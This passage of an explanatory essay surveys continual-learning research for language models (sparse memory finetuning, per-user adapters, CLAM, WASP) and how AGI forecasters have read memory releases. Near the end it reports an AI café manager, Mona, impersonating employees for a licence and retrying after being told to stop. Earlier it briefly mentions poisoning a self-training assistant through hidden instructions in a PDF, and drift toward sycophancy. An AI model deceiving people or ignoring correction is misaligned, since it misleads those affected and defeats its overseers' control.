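Nothing in this rule protects earlier knowledge, so training on the firm's sessions alone risks catastrophic interference. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, using many paraphrases of each. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, then fell by 89%. The score measures how well the words of an answer match the correct one.

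The model was weak to begin with. Its score was 0.14 out of 1 after training runs that barely changed it, so an 89% fall would take the score to about 0.02. A leading model's score could fall much further, but the model may also be harder to damage.

Mixing old examples into the new training data would help the model retain what it already learned. Lin and colleagues object that the amount of old material to rehearse grows with the model's experience. Developers also train modern models in several stages, and they would have to include material from each.

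### A LoRA adapter for each user

Giving each customer its own LoRA adapter keeps what the model learns from one customer out of another's conversations, and removing the adapter restores the original model.

But an adapter doesn't prevent forgetting while it is in use. In the same trivia experiment, the NaturalQuestions score fell by 71% with LoRA. The main weights hadn't changed, but the adapter affects the model's calculations on every input, including questions unrelated to what it learned.

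### Updating a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues tried to limit each update to the weights that matter for the new fact. They replaced one block in the middle of the network with a memory layer, a table of one million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both made of trainable weights. For each token, the model finds the slots whose keys match best and combines their values, so each token uses only a tiny part of the table.

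Their method, sparse memory finetuning, works in three steps:

1. Count how often the new text reads each slot.
2. Check how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary training text also read that slot.
3. Train the 500 slots that are most specific to the new text, and leave everything else fixed.

The score for slot *i* is

(*c*ᵢ / *C*) × ln(1,001 / (*b*ᵢ + 1))

where *c*ᵢ is the number of times the new text reads the slot, *C* is the total number of reads, and *b*ᵢ is the number of ordinary batches that read it. Suppose one slot gets 4% of the reads but all 1,000 ordinary batches use it too, perhaps because it helps with grammar. Its score is 0.04 × ln 1 = 0. Another slot gets only 2% of the reads, but just nine ordinary batches use it. It scores 0.02 × ln 100.1, or about 0.09, so training would change this slot and leave the one for grammar alone.

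With this method, the NaturalQuestions score fell by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. The selection rule was essential because training every slot the model read while processing the new text still caused a lot of forgetting. Some facts needed very few slots, such as the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*, for which 25 were enough.

A later test was less favourable. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to an existing model with 0.5 billion weights, trained it on 60,000 multiple-choice medical questions, and measured forgetting with trivia questions.

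| Method | Medical questions | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 36.9% | 25.2% |
| LoRA adapter | 39.0% | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% |

The sparse method forgot almost nothing, but it also learned only about half as much as the others. Its 2.5-point gain depended on a new rule for choosing slots, since the same design gained only 0.2 points with the original rule. LoRA might also have forgotten less if the researchers had stopped its training at a 2.5-point gain. But Lin and colleagues compared many settings of each method and found that theirs gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting, so its advantage probably doesn't come only from training less.

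*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) also adds memory layers to trained models and reports minimal forgetting. If this works on large models, companies could use the method without building a new model from scratch.

All these experiments teach models to answer questions. Lin and colleagues accept that retrieval is the natural way to handle plain facts today. They want agents that become better programmers with experience, but they haven't tested that yet.

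### Models that change as they read

*Titans* (2025), a paper from Google researchers, adds to the model a small neural network whose weights store what the model reads. Unlike an attention cache, this network stays the same size however much the model reads. The resulting models did better than standard ones with the same context window and could handle more than two million tokens. But the tests used tasks such as finding a hidden item in a long text, and didn't examine whether a model remembers a user who comes back a month later.

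*Nested Learning* (2025) treats a network as a set of connected learning problems, and it led to Hope, a design whose parts learn at different speeds. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a standard model's context changes with every token while its weights never change, and that Hope has several blocks that change at rates in between.

Suppose three blocks update every 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. If the bookkeeper's assistant handles 50,000 tokens a day, the fastest block changes 50 times a day, the middle one five times, and the slowest once every two days. The fastest block can adapt to this morning's work, while the slowest changes too rarely for one unusual morning to have much effect. This is similar to how the brain learns at two speeds, but with more speeds.

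Behrouz and colleagues don't think this is enough. The updates depend on the current context, so they can miss connections between new and old knowledge. Forgetting can also return when all the blocks update at the same time, which happens every 100,000 tokens in this example.

The researchers therefore add a sleep phase. The model activates unused weights in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what a faster block has learned, which leaves the old weights unchanged. It then generates its own practice material and trains on it, a step the researchers call dreaming. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same word for rewriting text, but this step changes the model's weights. The researchers report that sleep helped in tests involving new facts, long texts and continual learning.

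### CLAM: an adapter in a single pass

Training a separate adapter for each person takes many steps. A hypernetwork, which is a network that produces another network's weights, can produce an adapter in a single pass. Developers train the hypernetwork once on many people's histories. It can then turn a new person's sessions into an adapter without further training.

Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, combined this with a store of exact episodes. They released their system, CLAM (Carried Latent Adapter Memory), in November 2026. It processes each session as follows:

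1. The language model reads the session with its weights fixed, and the hypernetwork receives the internal numbers from every layer.
2. The hypernetwork compresses these numbers into a fixed set of slots, using what the slots already hold from earlier sessions.
3. A gate decides how much of each slot to replace.
4. The hypernetwork turns the slots into a LoRA adapter.

Leaving out a rescaling step, the gate updates a slot by the rule

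*q*ₙₑ𝓌 = (1 − *g*)*q*ₒₗ𝒹 + *gx*

where *x* is the new content and *g* is between 0 and 1. With *g* = 0.05, the slot keeps 95% of its old content. With *g* = 0.9, it keeps 10%. If a slot held the firm's invoice currency, the gate should stay near 0 until the firm switches to dollars and then open.

The adapter is about 7 MB for a model with four billion weights, and it stays that size however many sessions there are. CLAM also saves the original text in pieces of up to 1,800 characters. When a question arrives, CLAM uses a simple search to find the five pieces closest to it and adds them to the context window.

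To train the hypernetwork, the researchers generated about 900,000 examples with fictional users, some of whose details change over time. A larger model answered questions with the whole history in its context. The small model then had to give the same answers using only its adapter, so the hypernetwork learned to put useful information in the adapter.

### What each part of CLAM contributes

Suri and Manocha tested CLAM with three open models, each with two to seven billion weights. They used the standard 1,540 questions from LoCoMo and a sample of 173 from the shorter version of LongMemEval.

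| Benchmark and memory | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo: adapter only | 21.9% | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| LoCoMo: saved text only | 40.6% | 40.6% | 47.7% |
| LoCoMo: both | 47.7% | 51.6% | 55.3% |
| LongMemEval: adapter only | 15.6% | 15.0% | 15.6% |
| LongMemEval: saved text only | 35.3% | 41.6% | 46.8% |
| LongMemEval: both | 39.3% | 43.4% | 53.2% |

On LoCoMo, the adapter added 7 to 11 points to the score from saved text alone. On LongMemEval, it added 2 to 6 points, which could be chance with so few questions.

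The adapter helped most when the search missed the evidence. It added 12 to 15 points on those questions, which made up 36% of LoCoMo, and 3 to 10 points on the rest. When the models were given exactly the right passages, the adapter still added about five points for the two smaller models, but only 0.1 for Mistral, the largest.

CLAM also builds its memory quickly. With Qwen, it took about 10 seconds for a LoCoMo conversation, compared with 201 seconds for Mem0, which extracts facts as text. CLAM scored higher than Mem0 in five of the six comparisons. The exception was Qwen on LongMemEval, where Mem0 led by 6.4 points, a difference that could also be due to chance.

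Fine-tuning all of a model's weights on each conversation scored 33% to 39% on LoCoMo, better than CLAM's adapter alone. On LongMemEval's longer histories, it scored only 5% to 8%, about half the adapter's score or less. The adapter also did about equally well on recent and older evidence, while fine-tuning got worse as the evidence got older.

These results don't show how much information about a particular user the adapter stores. Part of the adapter is the same for every user, and training may have made it better at answering this kind of question in general. That could explain why the adapter helps even when the right passages are already in the context. The researchers showed that an adapter with random weights is useless, but they didn't report testing one built from someone else's conversations. If that adapter worked nearly as well, most of the gain would not come from memory of the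 user.

The measured gain also depends on the scoring method. A language model graded the answers in the table, and other graders mostly agreed with it. But counting only answers that contained the exact reference wording reduced the adapter's gain on LoCoMo to 2.9 points for Gemma, 2.0 for Qwen and 0.5 for Mistral.

In *WASP*, Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026) dealt with the first problem better. Their hypernetwork also carries forward a compact record of each user and produces an adapter from it. But they first trained the shared model, a seven-billion-weight version of Qwen, on the tasks themselves, so that little of any gain from the personal adapters would come from teaching the model the format. On tasks such as tagging films the way a particular user would, average accuracy was 55.7% without personal adapters, 64.8% with an adapter fine-tuned separately for each user, and 74.2% with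 WASP.

This is closer to the kind of taste Patel's editors pick up. But WASP's adapters seem to capture people's choices much better than their prose. On writing tasks, the overlap with what the user had written rose only from 0.360 to 0.370.

### Do weights blur exact facts?

The usual objection to storing experience in a model's weights is that the weights lose details, and CLAM's results support this. With only its adapter, CLAM answered fewer than a quarter of the LoCoMo questions, and Suri and Manocha accept that a memory of fixed size can't keep every name, date and figure.

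They reply that the adapter doesn't have to keep the details, because the saved text does. That works for an address or an invoice number. But a company could keep only the text and spend the money on better search, so the adapter has to be shown to help more than better search would. CLAM's basic search, which had no reranking, missed the evidence for more than a third of the LoCoMo questions. A stronger search would leave fewer gaps for the adapter to fill.

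The text memory and the adapter can also conflict. After the firm switches from euros to dollars, the text may include the change while the adapter still makes the model more likely to use euros. On LongMemEval questions about changed facts, adding the adapter lowered the score for two of the three models and raised it for the other. Each difference amounts to only two or three questions, which is too few to establish an effect but enough to justify further testing.

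A sensible division would put stable habits and patterns in the weights and changing facts in text. The bookkeeper's assistant would learn from training how disputes usually develop, and look up which currency to use. Dan Biderman, co-founder of Engram, a start-up that trains models on companies' own data, takes a similar view in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. He says the hard part is deciding what the model should internalise, and that constantly changing facts are difficult to put into weights.

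### Why products leave each user's weights alone

A company can process many users' requests together because they all use the same weights. CLAM merges its adapter into the model before answering, so each user would need a separate copy of the model. Keeping the adapters separate avoids this, and *S-LoRA* (2023) served up to 2,000 of them at once on one base model. At 7 MB each, 2,000 adapters would take 14 GB.

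Creating adapters also takes a lot of compute. Fine-tuning one on a LoCoMo conversation took 14.5 seconds with Qwen3-4B. If each run used one machine, doing this once for 100 million users would take almost 17,000 machine-days, and the leading models are far larger. A hypernetwork that processes only new sessions would reduce the compute needed for later updates.

An adapter also works only with the model it was made for. When a company releases a new model, it has to retrain the hypernetwork and rebuild every adapter from saved sessions, whereas the new model can read the old notes immediately.

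Companies test a model before release, but each adapter makes a slightly different model and might change again the next day. Suppose one adapter in 10,000 makes the assistant behave dangerously. A company that tested 1,000 adapters would have about a 90% chance of finding no dangerous ones, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. If 100 million users each had an adapter, about 10,000 of them would have a dangerous one.

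**Personal data** is harder to delete from an adapter than from a file of notes. The company could delete the session that a fact came from and rebuild the adapter from the rest. This is quick with a hypernetwork, but the company must have kept all the other sessions. If the fact had gone into weights that all users share, the company might have to return to an earlier copy of the model and repeat the later training without it.

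A personal adapter could also improve privacy. Xie and colleagues want to run the whole process on the user's device, so the history never leaves it.

Behaviour can also drift. An update can affect something nobody meant to change, as when medical training lowered trivia scores. An assistant that trained on its user's approval might gradually become too agreeable. Someone could also poison it, for example by hiding instructions in a PDF that it later trains on. A bad update is harder to spot than a bad note, which people can read, because it may show up only in what the assistant does. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* says companies need good answers on poisoning, audits and ways to undo an update before they let a deployed model change itself routinely.

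### Has any major assistant started doing this?

No major assistant appears to train separate weights for each user. *Continuous Learning*, a help page from Moveworks, which makes an assistant for businesses, says most assistants, including ChatGPT, don't train continually on conversations, partly for privacy reasons. As far as we know, Moveworks has no inside knowledge of ChatGPT, but its account matches OpenAI's description of its memory features.

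It is less clear whether some newer products learn by changing their weights. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how its dots learn. Meta's Muse Wonder models, which came out in October 2026, have a feature called Active Memory that keeps information across conversations, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta unveils Muse Wonder AI models for complex professional tasks*. The report doesn't explain how the feature works or suggest that it changes the weights.

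Gradient Flow guesses that learning in the weights will start with high-volume work where feedback is clear. Cursor fits that guess, since it updates the weights of models that all its users share.

Engram, co-founded by Biderman and Jessy Lin, comes closer to writing experience into a model's weights. Lin was lead author on the 2025 study of sparse memory finetuning. The two told Sequoia Capital that they train adapters for individual teams and are working with Notion, Microsoft and Harvey. Biderman says this can cut the number of tokens a model uses by a factor of 100, because the model no longer has to search for and reread the same material. He gave no test results, and Sequoia is an investment firm, not an independent tester. Engram also needs access to a model's weights, so it can work most easily with open models.

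### Evidence at product scale

The experiments with measured results used models of at most seven billion weights and mostly tested recall or short personal tasks. An AI company could learn much more from a randomised trial with one of its leading models. It would recruit several hundred firms and give them all the same notes and a strong search tool. A third would get nothing else, a third would also get an adapter trained on their own work, and a third would also get an adapter trained on the records of a fictional firm in the same business.

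The fictional firm's adapter would show how much of the benefit comes from general practice at the job. If it helped a firm as much as the firm's own adapter did, the company could build that practice into the next model for everyone and wouldn't need personal weights. If a firm's own adapter did better on new disputes, and the advantage grew over a year, the model would have learned something about that firm that notes and search didn't supply.

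The company should count all the computing used to train and serve the adapters, and give the other firms the same amount for search and notes. It should also report the largest drop in any older ability across all the adapters. To test deletion, it could remove a fact, rebuild the adapter, and check whether outsiders can distinguish it from one that never contained the fact.

Halfway through, the company should replace the main model and rebuild the adapters for the new one. If the firms then lost their advantage, what the assistant had learned would last only until the next release.

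## How forecasters have read memory releases since 2024

No company has published a trial like that, so forecasters have had to judge memory features from announcements, demonstrations and their own use. Few have changed a forecast date because of a memory feature. Their dates also refer to different events, from an AI learning a job as well as a person does to the release of any product its maker calls continual learning.

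### The dated forecasts

The table introduces Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, and Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | Even odds by 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | The same | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Khoja, October 2025 | A company publicly releases a model that scores above 95% on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI test | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 |
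| Patel, December 2025 | A company releases something it calls continual learning | Probably in 2026 |
| Patel, December 2025 | Continual learning reaches human level | Perhaps another 5 to 10 years |
| Douglas, December 2025 | Somebody solves continual learning "in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | Patel has no preference between an AI and a human editor after six months with each | About 50/50 for one to three years |
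| Manifold traders, May 2026 | Users can get a leading model that stores new information in its weights | 57% before 2028 |

Patel's first forecast was one of two bets in his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. In the other, he gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes, including finding the receipts and emailing people for missing invoices. He put learning on the job four years later, in 2032, because he saw no obvious way to add it to current models. But seven years seemed long enough for someone to find a way, since OpenAI had only just released GPT-1 seven years earlier.

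Patel expects the yearly chance of AGI to drop after 2030, when companies will no longer be able to increase their training compute fourfold or more each year. He therefore considers both superintelligence in 2028 and a fairly normal world into the 2040s plausible.

Mowshowitz was inclined to bet against Patel on both dates, but wanted to settle the details of the 2032 bet first. That was wise, because two people could easily disagree about whether an AI learns as "organically" as a person. He also quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who leans towards longer timelines but thinks this limitation could last until someone suddenly finds a "magic trick" that removes it. Patel expects a broken early version first, and plenty of warning. If Buterin is right, weak memory products are little help in predicting when AI will learn as people do.

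### Kokotajlo's argument from automated research

Kokotajlo's reply to the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast agreed with most of it. He called learning on the job their only serious disagreement, and his argument for an earlier date is mostly about the speed of research:

1. By about early 2028, AI becomes a "superhuman coder", better at programming than the best engineers at an AI company. Kokotajlo thinks this roughly matches Patel's milestone for taxes.
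2. Research on new methods speeds up.
3. The faster research leads to full automation of AI research and development, which speeds it up again.
4. Inventions that would have taken until 2032 at the normal pace arrive later in 2028.

AI would have to do research six times as fast on average to fit the four years of ordinary research from early 2028 to early 2032 into eight months.

Nobody knows whether it could. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin (2026) points out that experiments need scarce computer chips. A company that replaced all its staff with AI might only double its rate of progress, or increase it 10-fold or 20-fold. At double speed, the four years of research would take two, and AI would learn on the job by early 2030. At ten times the speed, the research would take about five months.

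Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, disputed the idea behind the last step, that automated research would soon produce human-like learning. He found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century.

Greenblatt falls between the two. His median for when AI starts to transform the world was roughly 2032, close to Patel's date. But he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI would probably automate AI research before it learned on the job as well as the best humans. If he and Kokotajlo are right about the order, human-like memory is a poor early warning because it would arrive after the event forecasters most want to anticipate.

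### Online learning in *AI 2027*

In Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027*, a company moves from fixed weights to weekly and then daily fine-tuning, increasingly on data from real work. The first version, which Kokotajlo calls "janky", arrives in early 2027, and better methods replace it by the middle of that year. (By June 2025 his own median for the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI rapidly improves itself, was 2028, a year later than when he was writing the scenario.)

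Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant mishandles a dispute on Tuesday. With weekly training, that mistake could be included in the training data at the weekend, and by Monday every firm's assistant would handle such disputes slightly differently. With daily training, the change could come on Wednesday. Because everyone shares the same weights, this training would teach the assistant about disputes in general more easily than about one customer in Lyon.

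ChatGPT's dreaming rewrites a text about one user, so it is not an early stage of this process. A forecaster who uses *AI 2027* as a guide should pay more attention to how often companies retrain models on real work. Cursor has already updated its coding model every five hours, more often than the fictional company does. But Cursor's model does one kind of work, and frequent updates matter only if the model learns something useful from each one.

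### What Khoja's dates assume

Khoja's forecast includes memory but doesn't give it a separate date. Memory storage is worth 10% of the AGI test, so even a model that is perfect at everything else needs more than half of the storage marks to score above 95%. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a public model will score above 95% by the end of 2028, which implies at least a 50% chance that one will earn more than half of the storage marks by then.

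His two dates also imply that if 2028 passes without success, he should put the chance of success by the end of 2030 at 60%, because 30 of the remaining 50 percentage points fall in those two years. His forecast allows for a delay without much loss of confidence, although he and Hiscott describe storage as the gap with the most uncertain timing.

The forecast's outcome could also depend on whether the testers count products' memory features as external tools, which the test's rules leave unclear.

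### What the forecasters have said since

Patel's forecast dates have hardly changed. If the first version of continual learning came out in 2026 and took another 5 to 10 years to reach human level, it would get there between 2031 and 2036, which includes his original date of 2032. In his February 2026 interview with Amodei, Patel repeated his complaint that he couldn't teach models to do a job better, and in June 2026 he was still describing learning on the job as the next big breakthrough.

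Amodei guessed that the video editor was one to three years away, which means it would arrive between February 2027 and February 2029. He was much surer about the longer term and put the chance that all this will happen within ten years at 95% to 99%.

Patel's prediction about AI revenue may come true early. In December 2025, he expected that by 2030 companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and models would start to earn hundreds of billions of dollars. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for a combined annual revenue rate of more than $200 billion by the end of that year. If they reach it, AI will have become very valuable well before it learns on the job. That would count against the idea that memory limits how useful AI can be, but not against Patel's view that AI needs memory to earn trillions.

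Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project also updated their timelines in 2026. They based these updates on time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue, so a memory feature can affect the updates only indirectly, for example by helping an agent with a longer task.

The time horizons come from the research organisation METR, which measures how long tasks take a skilled person and then finds the task length at which AI succeeds half the time. Wiblin notes that the people in this comparison have never seen the code. Someone who knew the code well might, in some cases, need only a tenth of the time. METR's measure therefore leaves out most of the advantage an experienced employee has over a newcomer, which is the advantage sceptics say AI lacks.

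### Reactions to the releases

ChatGPT began to draw on all past conversations in April 2025. Patel didn't mention the feature in the essay he published less than two months later. He wrote that a model loses its understanding of his style when the session ends, and that users can teach a model only by writing instructions. Mowshowitz mentioned memory in his reply, but only as one of several "incremental tricks".

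Lambert was more impressed, writing in August 2025 that ChatGPT's memory had become far better for him. He used this to support his forecast that its grasp of context would soon seem magical. Of the forecasters, he came closest to treating a memory product as evidence of faster progress, although he gave no date for human-like learning.

In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott described models as resetting with every new session. They quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said while discussing GPT-6 that "people want memory". They cited this as a sign that companies were working on the problem, but gave no credit for the memory features ChatGPT already had.

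**January 2026.** Google announced Personal Intelligence on 14 January, and about a week later Hassabis said that nobody had solved continual learning. That month Transformer published an article asking whether a solution might be close. Predictions from Amodei and Douglas and Google's research on Titans and Nested Learning prompted the article, which doesn't discuss Personal Intelligence. It compares Claude's memory to that of the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

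Even the research got a mixed reception. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model forget a little less. By contrast, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research on changing a model's weights could make the path to AGI shorter than people expect, if the methods scale and no other major obstacle appears.

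Ball's change of mind after working with Claude Opus 4.6 is a borderline case. He was reacting to a better model that could read his files, but the same files would have been available to an older model.

Anthropic announced dreaming in May 2026, and OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory in June. On 3 July, Wiblin recorded a review of seven pieces of evidence from 2026 about when AGI will arrive. They include revenue, time horizons, a mathematical result and AI's contribution to AI research, but no memory release. His timelines had shortened by about a year.

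The previous review, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, gave memory more prominence. It grouped some of its sources, including Patel's essay and Mowshowitz's reply, under the heading of the continual learning challenge. In July, Wiblin named learning efficiently from few examples, coping with unfamiliar situations, and original insight as abilities that models might still lack.

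The change seems to be due to the arrival of useful agents in late 2025. Wiblin says this surprised him because, as far as he could tell, nobody had made any progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles. He thinks agents became useful because larger training runs made models less likely to fail at any one step of a long task. Anyone who had predicted that agents would be unreliable until they could learn on the job should have taken the agents' success as evidence against the milestone's importance, even though no memory feature had changed.

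Wiblin's main evidence for a later date is that AI still does badly at messy jobs. One example is an experiment by the company Andon Labs, in which an AI called Mona manages a café in Stockholm. Mona sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to apply for an alcohol licence, and after being told to stop, it tried again in another employee's name. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

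Patel could reasonably cite Mona as an example of a worker that doesn't learn from correction. But Mona might have remembered the correction and thought it applied only to the first employee, in which case better memory wouldn't have helped. Wiblin blames the problems of a similar shop in San Francisco on poor long-term planning, which is hard to train because feedback is rare.

None of these forecasters has said that a memory product changed their dates. Patel had predicted a weak early version, so he had no reason to change his mind when weak versions appeared. Someone who had predicted in 2024 that assistants would still forget their users in 2026 would have had good reason to reconsider.

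### How far a release should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. Let *N* be the claim that human-like learning on the job is near, say within three years, and let *E* be some new evidence. Then

P(*N* | *E*) = P(*E* | *N*)P(*N*) / [P(*E* | *N*)P(*N*) + P(*E* | not *N*)P(not *N*)]

All the numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster starts with a 20% chance that the ability is near. A company then releases a new memory feature. The forecaster thinks such a release was 90% likely if the ability is near, and 80% likely if it isn't, because customers want an assistant that remembers them in either case. The new probability is

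(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 22%

Suppose instead that independent testers show that an assistant got much better at new tasks over six months while its model stayed the same. The forecaster thinks this result was 50% likely if the ability is near, but only 10% likely if it isn't:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 56%

The second result was much less likely than the release, but it moves the forecast far more. It was five times as likely to happen if the ability is near as if it is not, while the release was only 1.125 times as likely.

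An expected event can still be informative if it doesn't happen. If no company had released a memory feature, the forecaster should have lowered their estimate from 20% to 11%, since (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11.

Several small updates can also add up to too large a change. Five releases like the first would raise the forecast from 20% to 31% if each were independent evidence. But companies copy each other's features, so the fifth release may add almost no evidence beyond the first four.

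Reasonable people can disagree about the two likelihoods. Someone who thinks notes are enough might consider a big improvement in note-taking 90% likely if human-like learning is near and 40% likely if it isn't. After seeing that improvement, they should raise their estimate that human-like learning is near from 20% to 36%. Someone who thinks the weights have to change would hardly change their estimate.

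A forecast for AGI should move less than a forecast for memory if AGI also requires other advances. Suppose AGI within three years requires human-like learning and one other advance, which has an independent 50% chance of happening. The skill result would raise the chance of AGI from 10% to 28%, while the product release would raise it only to 11%.

### Goalposts and product names

People who expect AGI soon often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. Patel accepts that the accusation is often fair, but he defends moving them when AI passes an old test and still can't do the work. He now defines AGI as AI that can fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

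Patel described his AI video editor in June 2025, so it is easy to check whether he has since changed his standard for memory. He is applying the same standard when he says that the systems of 2026 fall short of that description. He would be changing it if an AI editor came to understand his taste as well as a person does after six months and he then said that this wasn't really learning. Someone who complained in 2023 that ChatGPT forgot their name, and who now says that remembering names doesn't count, has either changed their standard or described it badly the first time.

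The opposite mistake is to treat a product's name as evidence of what it can do. A company could call any program that edits notes overnight "dreaming". Patel forecast that a company would release something it calls continual learning, which a name alone could fulfill. OpenAI wrote in its Japanese launch post that dots learn continuously from feedback, so on a loose reading the forecast came true in September 2026. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed how dots learn or shown that they get better at a job. Douglas's forecast is just as hard to judge, since he didn't say what would count as satisfying.

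Betting questions need stricter wording. Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* uses LMArena's public ranking of language models. To count, a top-ten model must store new information in its weights, during use or between sessions, and ordinary users must have access to this feature. Text placed in the context window doesn't count, so ChatGPT's dreaming doesn't qualify. A related Manifold question lists examples that would qualify, such as updating a LoRA adapter between sessions.

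The 57% forecast for this question is consistent with Patel's forecast of 2032, because the question's rules set no standard for how well the model learns. A top model with an adapter that learned only the user's favourite colour would meet them.

An earlier question, Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, stood at 40% in October 2025. It resolves yes if a major new idea helps models learn from their context, for example from their own mistakes during a task. Gains from scaling alone don't count, nor does a paper that only claims a very good result. The model's weights don't have to change, so a breakthrough could resolve this question without resolving the other one.

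Neither question tests whether an assistant improves at a job over months. A question that did would need to specify the job and the standard in advance, and Patel and Kokotajlo could bet on it without first agreeing on what to call the ability. An example would be whether, by the end of 2028, an assistant running on the same model throughout will improve at least 80% as much as new employees over six months of handling disputed invoices, as measured on new, private tasks.
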